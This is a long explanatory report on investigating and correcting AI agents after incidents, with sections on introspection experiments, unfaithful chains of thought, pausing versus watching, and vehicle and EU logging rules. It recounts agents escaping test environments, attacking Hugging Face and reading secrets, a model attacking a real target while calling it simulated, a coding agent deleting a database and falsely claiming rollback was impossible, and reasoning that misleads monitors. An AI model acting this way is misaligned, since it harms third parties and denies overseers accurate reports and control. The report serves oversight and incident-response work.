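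Anthropic also checked for bias without relying on the model to admit it. It showed separate copies of the research model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies took 66% of the pieces as signs of the real internet, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. For Mythos 5, the figures were 79% and about 1%.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

A model's answer about its own past sometimes draws on more than the transcript. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic, first published in 2025, that tested whether models can report on their internal states. One experiment presented someone else's words as the model's own, which also happens when a supervisor corrects an agent by typing the right account number straight into its draft.

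The researchers showed a model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. They filled in a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's own answer, then asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

A model could disown a word by working out from scratch what it would have said, or by drawing on what it had internally prepared to say. To find out which, Lindsey changed the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. He recorded the activations when the model was about to talk about bread, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference while the model was reading the original sentence. The text stayed the same, but the model disowned "bread" less often. Sometimes it claimed the word as its own and made up a reason why it had come to mind.

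Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, he added the pattern for an unrelated word. This didn't produce the effect, so the cause wasn't interference in general. Adding the right pattern only after the filled-in word had no similar effect either, so the model's answer depended partly on its internal state before that word. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

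This helps anyone who wants to know whether an agent wrote a particular line, because the agent's answer can draw on more than the visible text. But the same experiment also produced false claims of authorship with invented reasons, and the supervisor's manager could not tell from the wording that such an answer was false.

In another experiment, Lindsey told the models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The production models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Under these conditions, a "yes" is therefore fairly strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" is only weak evidence against one. If an injection is as likely as not and every failure counts as a "no", a "no" lowers the chance of an injection only from 50%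 to 44%.

Lindsey warns that introspection still usually fails and that the set-up is unlike anything models encounter in ordinary use. When he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only two of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) later found a similar ability in an open model, with the same dependence on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, they injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model reported only 0.3% of the injections, although its internal activity contained clear signs of them. After reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, and its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. It was worse at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected.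 Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.2 or so.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites further evidence that noticing an injected concept and identifying it are separate abilities, and that models often make up what the concept was. It also reports that Rivera and Africa trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. Training could therefore make agents' reports about themselves more reliable, but these experiments only cover injected concepts. An agent's reasons for choosing one supplier's account over another are harder to check, because nobody planted them and so there is no known right answer to compare with the agent's report.

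### The database that could be recovered

Many of an agent's claims after an incident are about the outside world rather than its own reasoning. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin posted that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted his production database during a code freeze, despite instructions not to touch anything. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back.

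It is unclear from Vanlightly's retelling whether the agent had tried the rollback or was guessing. Either way, the claim was easy to test. A user who believed it without testing it might have started to rebuild the database by hand, possibly overwriting the old data or the traces of what the agent had done.

Vanlightly also describes a case in which Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, lost a user's files. Its command to create a folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed and moved the files there one by one, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to undo this, it looked for the files in the nonexistent folder. Looking at the disk revealed the error, which further questioning would not have done because the agent's account was consistent with its own earlier statements.

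### Does the chain of thought name the real cause?

Reasoning written before a correction is free of hindsight, but it can still leave out what drove the action. In a study Anthropic published in April 2025, researchers added hints about the answers to questions they gave models, then checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their chain of thought. TechRepublic's *Which Two AI Models Are 'Unfaithful' at Least 25% of the Time* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so detail isn't evidence that an explanation is complete.

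The researchers also rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. According to Bug's *AI lažno prikazuje svoj proces zaključivanja*, the models soon chose those answers over 99% of the time but mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought. Training on harder tasks made the reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at no more than 28%.

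A supervisor's message is also a hint, and it may influence the agent without the agent mentioning it. The log's record of whether the agent saw the message is therefore a safer guide to its possible influence than the agent's silence about it.

These models are old, and the rates may be different for current ones, though not necessarily better. OpenAI has stated that monitorability, meaning how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, decreased in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

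### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

In July 2026, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour. Its models had often written that the internet they were using was simulated, and the company took these statements to reflect what the models believed.

US Representative Greg Casar and 21 colleagues questioned this in a letter of 10 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They cited Anthropic's own study of hints and asked whether the company had tested the stated belief by any other means, such as examining the models' internal activity or re-running them with changed evidence. If it hadn't, they asked why the transcripts alone were enough to classify the incidents.

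Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter, Casar (2026) quotes the company as writing that Mythos 5 had "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". He called the reply insufficient, partly because it mentioned follow-up experiments without giving their results, and asked for full answers by 15 September. There appears to be no direct public reply to this letter. But Anthropic included experiments of the kind he asked about in its September assessment, where it also accepted that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

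In one experiment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to uploading the harmful package. With the original evidence, the possibility that the target was real appeared in the model's reasoning in about 11% of re-runs. With stronger signs of a real system, this rose to 88%. Yet the model acted outside its test environment in about 45% of re-runs in both cases. If the attack had been acceptable to the model because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

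The belief did matter, however. When the tool's output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The stated belief seems to have been partly an excuse and partly a real condition for the upload, and I don't see how anyone could have worked that out from the transcript.

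The same method supported the account given by Opus 4.7, which had written that its target was real but part of the exercise. The model acted against the target in about 69% of unmodified re-runs, and in about 67% after the researchers added a record showing that the company was a real business. The rate fell to 23% with a banner stating that access was not permitted and to zero with a note from the operator, so the model's behaviour depended on permission, as its reasoning had suggested.

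Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Mythos 5's reasoning at 234 actions described the environment as simulated, but at 44 of these the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. The model may have had doubts it didn't write down. But the tool's output can also be made up, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

### How much weight should it get?

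Even after withdrawing its July claim, Anthropic trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face also learned a lot from the agents' reasoning. In a thread archived by The Code, one of them wrote that the team had gained a "pretty good aggregate understanding" of that reasoning on some important topics, including whether the agents knew their actions were undesired and how they thought about deceiving people. Network logs could hardly have answered those questions. The same investigator expected this kind of work to get harder.

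Casar's objection still holds for a single finding about a single run. A pattern across a thousand transcripts can be reliable even if many of them are misleading, as long as they don't all mislead in the same direction, but the wholesaler's manager has only one line of reasoning from one run.

Anthropic's tests of an automated monitor that reads transcripts after a run show that a model's written reasoning can either mislead a monitor or help it. With the chain of thought included, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify them as allowed. It flagged about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning. In the research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't written about the harm it had noticed. An operator can guard against both failures by having one monitor read the full transcript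 and another read only the actions and results. METR found that AI readers make other mistakes too, so a person should read the passages on which a finding depends.

### Questioning the invoice agent

The wholesaler should save the agent's reasoning before a correction takes effect. The scaffold can write the reasoning to the log as the model produces it, so that the log keeps the unfinished text even after an emergency stop mid-step. If the provider withholds the reasoning, the wholesaler should, as soon as it knows there is a problem, ask the provider to preserve the relevant responses.

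The manager should question copies of the agent that have not seen the correction. She can restore the snapshot from just before 10:02:26 and ask "What are you going to do next?" Asking "Is the account number right?" would repeat the supervisor's correction in different words. She should use a fresh copy for each question, because the first question and its answer would influence the answer to the second. She should also keep the questions out of the live run, where they would become part of the agent's context.

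Questioning one copy of the system at one point in its run isn't enough. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might peaked at about 88% soon after the model decided to upload the package, then dropped to about 15% by action 250. It was near zero after the first compaction and jumped to about 40% after the second. An investigator who questioned the model only at the end would have had a poor idea of what it would have acknowledged when it made the decision.

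The wording of the question also affects the answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the researchers described its reply as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. The manager should therefore try several wordings, record each one with its answer, and keep the first answer even if the agent later changes it.

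She then has to check each claim against something the agent didn't write. She can use logs to settle claims about events, but she needs branches to check claims about the agent's reasons or about what would have happened.

| What the agent might claim | What the manager can check |
|---|---|
| "I never sent money to Marsh Packing" | The bank's log of payments |
| "The register listed only one Marsh" | The register's own record of what it returned |
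| "Nobody can recall the payment" | The bank's answer to a recall request |
| "My review would have caught the mistake" | Branches without the correction, in which the agent paid the right account in 14 of 40 |
| "I thought the payment system was a test" | Branches with clearer signs that the system is real |

Some claims, such as the agent's statement that it had felt unsure about the name, can't be checked against any log or experiment. The manager can still quote such a statement in her report, noting the question that prompted it and whether the agent had already seen the correction, but she shouldn't rely on it when deciding about unsupervised work.

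## Should an operator stop the system at once or watch it first?

The supervisor's manager could question copies of the invoice agent because the wholesaler had a snapshot from before the correction. In an emergency there may be no snapshot yet, and the agent can do more damage while someone takes one.

Suppose the agent starts paying old invoices a second time, one every 30 seconds, at £2,000 each. If the supervisor stops it immediately, she limits the loss but may never learn why it started. She would learn more by watching for ten minutes, but the wholesaler would pay out another £40,000.

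### The case for stopping at once

Agents work quickly, and some of their actions can't be undone. On 11 July 2026, an OpenAI agent ran its first command on one of Hugging Face's production servers. Within 13 hours, according to OpenAI, agents had administrator-level access to several of the company's server clusters. An operator who planned to watch overnight and decide in the morning would have been too late to prevent that access.

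Delay also allowed more harm on 19 July. In the five and a half hours between OpenAI's alert and the first stopped runs, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. Responders probably spent much of that time working out what was going on, because they connected the alert to ExploitGym only later. They had to either identify the right runs before stopping them or stop everything.

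An operator can also stop the agent without knowing what is wrong with it, but needs a correct diagnosis to watch it safely. The operator has to be confident that the agent can't get out of its test environment, and an alert about strange behaviour is a reason to doubt that.

### The case for watching first

If an operator stops a run, the record covers only what the system did before the stop. If someone at Anthropic had interrupted the internal research model during its attack on a real company, nobody would know that it could end the attack on its own.

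To stop all of the behaviour, the operator may also need to know its extent. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a checklist for the first four hours after an agent causes harm, warns that an agent may leave scheduled tasks, other agents and new accounts active after its own process has ended.

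A sudden stop can also destroy the evidence needed to explain what happened. The checklist cites an agent that kept deleting from a user's inbox despite repeated stop commands, until the operator killed the process at the machine. The main question afterwards was what compaction had removed from the agent's context, and the accepted answer is the operator's own reconstruction.

The checklist's compromise is to watch for 60 seconds before acting, if that is safe. For the invoice agent, this would cost two more payments, or £4,000. It would also add little if the scaffold already logs every step, because the log would contain the same behaviour whether or not anyone was watching. (The checklist describes itself as not yet tested in real incidents.)

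### What do computer security teams do?

Security teams have long faced the same choice with human attackers. In its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), the US standards agency NIST described how some organisations move an attacker into a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can watch the attacker and gather more evidence. NIST advised against watching an attacker in any other way, because an organisation that knowingly lets a break-in continue may be liable if the attacker goes on to harm others. It also warned that containment can itself cause damage, since some malicious programs destroy data when they lose their connection.

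NIST's current text, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), asks teams to balance a quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. It still mentions the sandbox, but says that the delay can be dangerous and that the team should talk to its legal department first. It gives few practical details because, according to NIST's *incident response* page, these change too often and vary too much between organisations for a single fixed publication.

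An operator can pause an agent between two steps, copy it and watch the copy somewhere safe. NIST's guidance on human attackers doesn't cover this option.

### Which evidence disappears first?

Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, also known as RFC 3227, recommend collecting evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. They advise against shutting a machine down before the collection is complete. Their order can be adapted to an agent as follows:

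| Evidence on an ordinary computer | Nearest equivalent for an agent | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Processor registers and cache | The step the model is writing, and any context the scaffold has not saved | Within seconds, or when the scaffold stops |
| Memory, running processes and network connections | Working memory of the scaffold and tools, other agents it has started, open login sessions | When the container stops or the sessions expire |
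| Temporary files | Downloads and scratch files in the container | When the container resets |
| Disk | Notes files, work in progress, stored credentials | When someone wipes or rebuilds the machine |
| Logs on other machines | Transcripts, the model provider's records, the bank's log | When the retention period ends, often after about 30 days |
| Physical set-up and network layout | Model version, settings and the list of permissions | When someone changes them |
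| Archives | Backups and old snapshots | When someone deletes them |

The problem in the first row is small if the scaffold sends each input and output to another machine as it runs, because a sudden stop then destroys at most one unfinished step of the transcript. Without such logging, the context may exist only in the scaffold's memory, and ending the process deletes it.

The container is harder to protect, because an agent can change its files and start programs at any moment. Revoking a credential can stop the harm, but it may also remove the easiest record of what the agent was able to do. The supervisor should therefore note each permission and the time as she revokes it.

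The evidence to save first isn't necessarily the most important. The bank's log may be the best evidence of where the money went, but it will still exist in an hour, so she should start with the container.

### Pause, copy, then decide

The third position is that an operator who has prepared well rarely has to choose between stopping and watching. Brezinski and Killalea's own steps lend this some support, since they call for cutting off outside ways of changing the evidence before collecting it.

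AI Investigations applies the idea to agents by ranking four measures from mildest to most severe: revoking the agent's access at the services it uses, disconnecting its network, suspending its process with the memory intact, and killing the process. It advises using the mildest one that stops the harm, and killing the process only if nothing else works. If the bank revokes the invoice agent's login, the duplicate payments stop, but the agent's context, container and running programs survive. The supervisor can then pause the agent, take a snapshot and let a copy continue with a simulated bank.

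This works well for a single agent with a tested snapshot system. In the systems described earlier, a snapshot takes milliseconds, so the supervisor would lose almost no time by taking one.

Pausing works less well for a large group of agents. To get a usable copy of OpenAI's 1,200 agents and their message board, responders would have had to pause everything at the same moment. If they had paused only half of the agents, the other half might have noticed their partners had stopped responding and acted differently. Outside services would also have kept running, so a payment already on its way would still have arrived.

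The copy may also behave differently from the original if it notices that the bank is simulated. An operator who has prepared can therefore stop the agent at once and lose little evidence, but may still not fully learn how far the agent would have gone.

### The decision of 27 June

On 27 June 2026, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its internal research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

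The agents gained administrator access to the service on 28 June and began to run their own code on it the next day. OpenAI did not take the service offline until 5 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began six days later. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

A stop on 27 June would probably have prevented the week of activity that followed, provided that OpenAI ended all the runs involved, but it could not have undone the administrator access that the agents already had.

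The effect of an earlier stop on the later attack is much less certain. OpenAI stopped the agents' activity on the service on 5 July, made repairs and restarted, and agents then got out through a different flaw. The same repair and restart a week earlier might have led to the same result. To avoid that, OpenAI would have needed to find out why its agents were talking to each other and change something about the model or the tasks. A stop on the on-call staff's advice would have given it time to do this, but it might not have used that time well.

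Hindsight also can't show whether the advice was reasonable. That depends on what the staff knew and on how often similar alerts turn out to be harmless. A stop is worth it if

p × H > C + V,

where p is the probability that the alert is serious, H is the harm a stop would then prevent, C is the cost of the interruption and V is the value of evidence that only an uninterrupted run could provide. Suppose that one such alert in 100 is serious, that a stop would then prevent £1 million of harm, that an interruption costs £2,000 and that the lost evidence is worth £3,000. The left side is £10,000 and the right side £5,000, so the operator should stop, even though 99 of every 100 stops will look unnecessary afterwards.

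The real values for 27 June are unknown, but the case for a pause was strong even without hindsight. The staff knew that agents were using a service in an unintended way and moving through the network. Pausing a test inconveniences researchers but doesn't cut off customers. In the staff's defence, ExploitGym measures hacking ability, so some suspicious activity may have seemed normal.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had already seen message-board use and forbidden internet access about a month before. OpenAI's report doesn't say whether the on-call staff knew this, but it does say that the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know the message board existed in early July.

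This is why the 27 June case is a poor test of watching first. OpenAI let the evaluation continue but apparently assigned nobody to study it, and METR later saw no board messages from the following nine days. OpenAI took the risk of leaving the agents running without collecting the evidence that might have justified that risk.

### Thirty minutes to dismiss an alert

OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a monitoring alert about it is false. Its monitors now read agents' chains of thought as well as their actions, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

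Staff now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas before they needed a reason to stop it. The scanning on 27 June was real, so under the new rule they should have paused the evaluation. They might still have dismissed the alert if they considered network scanning normal in a hacking test, and OpenAI's description doesn't make clear whether such an alert would count as "false".

On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause within 30 minutes of the alert, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. This assumes that the rule covers alerts from both the security tool and the new monitors, and that responders could have worked out what to pause in half an hour. OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations for a particular agent, task or type of work, which should make the second assumption more realistic.

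OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. An earlier page helps only if it leads to a pause, and the alert on 27 June did not lead to one.

In a new incident on 20 September, an agent in training got past network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run ended only after about two and a half hours.

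The delay may have come from a technical failure rather than a slow decision. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, and Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות* adds that engineers had to end the run by hand. A time limit on the decision to stop doesn't help much if the switch doesn't work. OpenAI later paused training a second time, and Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) describes the security upgrades OpenAI had made since the Hugging Face attack as insufficient.

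Mediafax also reports that OpenAI misinterpreted some alerts. When an agent didn't get the information it was looking for, OpenAI took this as a sign that the agent had failed to reach the outside, although its requests had got through. A team that made this mistake could confidently dismiss a real alert well within 30 minutes.

### Anthropic's automatic stop

Anthropic went further in August 2026 and automated the first decision to stop an agent. For its internal high-risk evaluations, it built a classifier to detect agents that aggressively probe or try to escape the test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. When the classifier detects one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside partners who test its models with reduced safeguards to run a monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise if an agent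 goes beyond its scope.

Ending the task suits evaluations because researchers can run them again. It is also safer than blocking one action, since Mythos 5 often tried something similar after a block. The disadvantage is that the record ends with the attempt. Anthropic doesn't mention taking a snapshot before the task ends, but if it took one, researchers could still continue a copy under controlled conditions.

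Automatic stops are riskier in training, where a model may learn to evade the monitor rather than stop the behaviour. Anthropic therefore uses a modified version of the classifier to avoid rewarding evasion, but doesn't explain what it changed.

The wholesaler might prefer an automatic pause, because the supervisor could let the invoice agent carry on if the pause was a mistake. If a guard mistakenly ended the agent halfway through a batch, some suppliers would go unpaid and someone would have to work out which ones. NIST suggests that teams consider automating some containment, such as halting an infected container, but says that people should also be able to choose measures manually.

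### A sequence for a correction

These cases suggest five steps, in the order shown here for the duplicate payments:

| Step | In the invoice run | When to skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the harmful permission | The bank revokes the agent's payment login | The harm doesn't depend on one permission, the agent can restore its own access, or losing access halfway would be dangerous |
| Pause | The scaffold stops sending input to the model, and the host machine freezes running programs | A frozen agent would endanger someone, for example because it controls equipment, or the pause fails and only ending the run will work |
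| Take a snapshot | The host saves the context, memory and files | Harm continues during the copying |
| Record the reason | The supervisor selects "duplicate payments", and the log adds her name and the time | Never, but she can do it afterwards if the danger isn't over |
| Correct or end | She tells the agent which invoices are already paid, or ends the run | The alarm was false, or investigators or the law require the system to stay as it is |

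Revoking the agent's permission comes first because the bank can do it without relying on the agent's machine. A pause depends on the scaffold and may not stop other agents or scheduled payments. Revoking access is much easier if each run has its own login. Many of OpenAI's research runs shared one login for the package service, so cutting off one agent's access would have affected the others.

But cutting a permission is also a correction, and the agent may react to it. OpenAI found that the models behind the Hugging Face attack increasingly probed their surroundings during training, particularly when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. In May, an agent that couldn't open the online files its task required tried to break into the package service. If a payment is refused, the invoice agent might try another account or email the supplier. What it does after the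 refusal isn't evidence of how it behaves with its usual permissions.

The supervisor can reduce this problem by pausing the agent before the bank's refusal enters its context. The scaffold would hold the refusal back, so the snapshot would capture the agent before it had any information about the change. If a pause is immediate and has proved reliable in tests, she can pause the agent first and cut the permission while it is frozen.

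Most corrections don't need all five steps. When the supervisor types "check the account number" and the scaffold is still holding the payment for approval, there is no harm to contain, so an automatic snapshot and a recorded reason are enough.

The wholesaler should decide in advance who may pause the agent and which signs justify a pause. NIST notes that agreed criteria make containment decisions easier and faster. The wholesaler should also rehearse the whole procedure, time it from the alert to the agent's last action, and check that nothing is still running. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind the attack. It later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

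## What do laws and standards require?

The wholesaler is largely free to decide how it pauses its agent and what it records when it does. Carmakers have much less freedom, because regulators have detailed rules on recording whether the person or the system was driving. Investigators need to know this after a crash involving a car that can drive itself.

### The recorder in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate within a lane at up to 130 km/h. They work only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver can take over at any time. The system can also prompt the driver to take over, which the regulation calls a transition demand.

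Every car with such a system must have a data storage system for automated driving, a recorder that shows how the system and the driver interacted. These are the entries that matter most for corrections:

| Event | Reasons the recorder must tell apart | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | None | A run starts |
| Deactivation | The driver used the off switch, steered, or pressed the accelerator or brake while holding the wheel | A person stops the agent or takes over the task |
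| Transition demand | A planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned one such as roadworks, an absent or unresponsive driver, a system failure, or the driver's use of the brake, accelerator or indicator | The agent asks for help |
| Reduced or suppressed driver input | None | The agent doesn't carry out a correction |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre | None | The agent brings itself to a safe stop |

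Each entry needs a date, a time to the nearest second and, where the regulation lists reasons, the reason. It must also be possible to tell which software version the car was running. If several entries have the same time, the record must show their order. These requirements cover much of what a good log entry for a correction should contain, but not the driver's own reason. The entry would be the same whether the driver turned the wheel to avoid a hazard or to leave the motorway.

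Designers of agent logs could easily forget the entry for suppressed input. The driving system may weaken or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. The record then shows that a person tried to correct the system and that the correction had little or no effect. An agent's log needs the same kind of entry for a message that the scaffold received but never added to the context.

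The recorder's clock may be wrong by up to one second, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 36 metres. This doesn't affect the order of entries within one recorder, but it can matter when an investigator compares the recorders of two cars.

When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest entries first. A note in the regulation gives 2,500 timestamps as a possible capacity for six months of use, or about 14 a day. The data must survive a crash, and the manufacturer must protect it against manipulation such as erasure. Where privacy law requires it, the data read out after a crash replaces the date and time of each entry with the number of seconds between that entry and the crash trigger. This hides when the person was driving but keeps the order of events.

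The recorder shows who was driving, but it can't show what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over. Waymo needed simulations for that. According to meeting records collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the working group wanted the data mainly to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control, rather than to determine liability.

### The new rule for fully automated driving

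The version of Regulation 157 described here took effect in January 2023, and the UN has since adopted supplements to it. A British proposal of May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. It would also replace "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction. The two words describe different events in the record, because the regulation defines an override as an input that takes priority while the system is still active.

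A broader rule, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. It is one of the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which a UN forum approved in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at about the end of January 2027. The forum also adopted a parallel text for countries that prefer to write the requirements into their own laws, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the software vendor AUTOCRYPT.

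The new rule also requires a recorder, and this one should show more of what the system was responding to. UN guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* calls for timed entries when a driving feature is switched on or off, when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for, and when it falls back to a safer state. The recorder should also save the vehicle's movements and sensor data around events such as collisions. The driver may be able to read the basic entries without an expert, because GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a requirement to make data on activation and deactivation available on the car's display, with privacy limits on the exact times.

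### Why 30 seconds?

US regulators deal with handovers through crash reports. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*. The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. NHTSA issued this version in April 2025, and it took effect on 16 June.

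A crash must be reported only if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021) describes the same window in the original order, so the three amendments have not changed it. The crash must also be serious enough. For driver assistance, NHTSA lists a death, a trip to hospital, a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, and an airbag deployment. For automated driving systems, some less serious crashes must be reported as well.

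Some invented numbers show what a narrower window would hide. Suppose that 100 cars crash after using driver assistance at some point in the last 30 seconds:

| When the driver took over | Crashes | Counted if the system must be on at impact | Counted with a 5-second window | Counted with a 30-second window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never; the system was still on | 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In the last 5 seconds | 35 | No | Yes | Yes |
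| 5 to 30 seconds before impact | 25 | No | No | Yes |
| Total counted | | 40 | 75 | 100 |

If NHTSA counted only systems that were on at impact, it would miss the 35 crashes in which the driver had a few seconds at most to handle a situation the system had helped create. A manufacturer could also improve its figures without preventing any crashes, by designing the system to hand control to the driver whenever a collision looked likely. The wholesaler's figures would similarly look better than they should if it left out every run that the supervisor had corrected.

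The wide window also takes in crashes that the driver alone caused. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 800 metres in 30 seconds, so the reports include drivers who switched the system off, drove on normally and then made a mistake. A report therefore shows only that the system may have contributed. To find out whether it did, an investigator needs the kind of detail that a Regulation 157 recorder provides, but the US order requires companies to report crashes, not to fit a recorder.

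The order also doesn't cover corrections that work. If a driver takes over and avoids a crash, no report is required, however badly the system was driving.

Companies now have more time to report crashes. The original order required them to report serious crashes within one day. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), the second amendment introduced a five-day limit for some less serious crashes of automated driving systems. The third amendment applies the five-day limit to serious crashes too. In 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office for approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years.

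### What does the EU's AI Act require in a log?

Most of the duties in the AI Act (European Union, 2024) apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, policing and running critical infrastructure. Paying suppliers is not listed as a high-risk use, so the provisions below would not normally apply to the wholesaler's agent.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation. The article gives a minimum list of what to log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

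Of the records Article 12 requires, the names of those people come closest to a record of a correction. The Act doesn't explicitly require a log entry each time someone corrects a system, which is surprising because Article 14 requires that people be able to override a high-risk system's output and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. A regulator could argue that Article 12 covers overrides as events relevant to identifying risk, since people usually override a system when something looks wrong. That argument seems sound to me, but a provider could read Article 12 differently and log only the system's inputs, outputs and errors.

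Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name, to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both articles cover only the logs that the provider or deployer controls, and other laws, especially on data protection, may change the period.

### Would an emergency stop or a patch break Article 73(6)?

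After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to notify the authorities, investigate and take corrective action. Under Article 73(6), the provider must also inform the authorities before performing "any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Suppose a water company uses a high-risk AI system to run its pumps. At 03:10 on Monday, the system floods a pumping station and wrecks it. An engineer at the water company stops the system at 03:14. The provider installs a patch at 09:00 and reports the incident on Tuesday afternoon.

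The provider reported on time, but it had already changed the system by then. Freshfields, a law firm, gives the reporting deadlines as 15 days for an ordinary serious incident, 10 days after a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The engineer's stop almost certainly doesn't breach Article 73(6), because the prohibition applies to the provider and she works for the deployer. Even if the provider had stopped the system, doing so to prevent further flooding is not an investigation. Reading the Act as forbidding a stop would also be strange, since Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system they have reason to think presents a risk.

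It is harder to say whether the patch was a breach. The provision restricts investigations that alter the system, but the same paragraph also requires corrective action, so a provider could say that it was repairing the system rather than investigating it. That defence is weaker if its engineers installed the patch to see whether the fault would disappear, which is a common way to find a cause. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, reads the provision more broadly. On its reading, until the authorities know, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect the evaluation of the causes, so the patch at 09:00 was a breach whatever its purpose.

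| Action before the authorities know | Narrow reading: only investigations that alter the system | Broad reading: any alteration that could affect the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The provider stops the system | Allowed | Probably allowed, though less clearly if the stop erases evidence |
| The provider installs a patch purely as a repair | Allowed | Breach, if it could affect the evaluation |
| The provider changes settings on the live system to find the cause | Breach, if it could affect the evaluation | Breach, if it could affect the evaluation |
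| The provider experiments on a copy and leaves the original alone | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

The narrow reading fits the text better, but a sensible provider would follow the broad one because it takes so little effort. Article 73(6) requires the provider to inform the authorities but not to wait for their permission, and the Act allows an incomplete first report. A short message at 08:55 would have been enough if it mentioned the patch as well as the flood.

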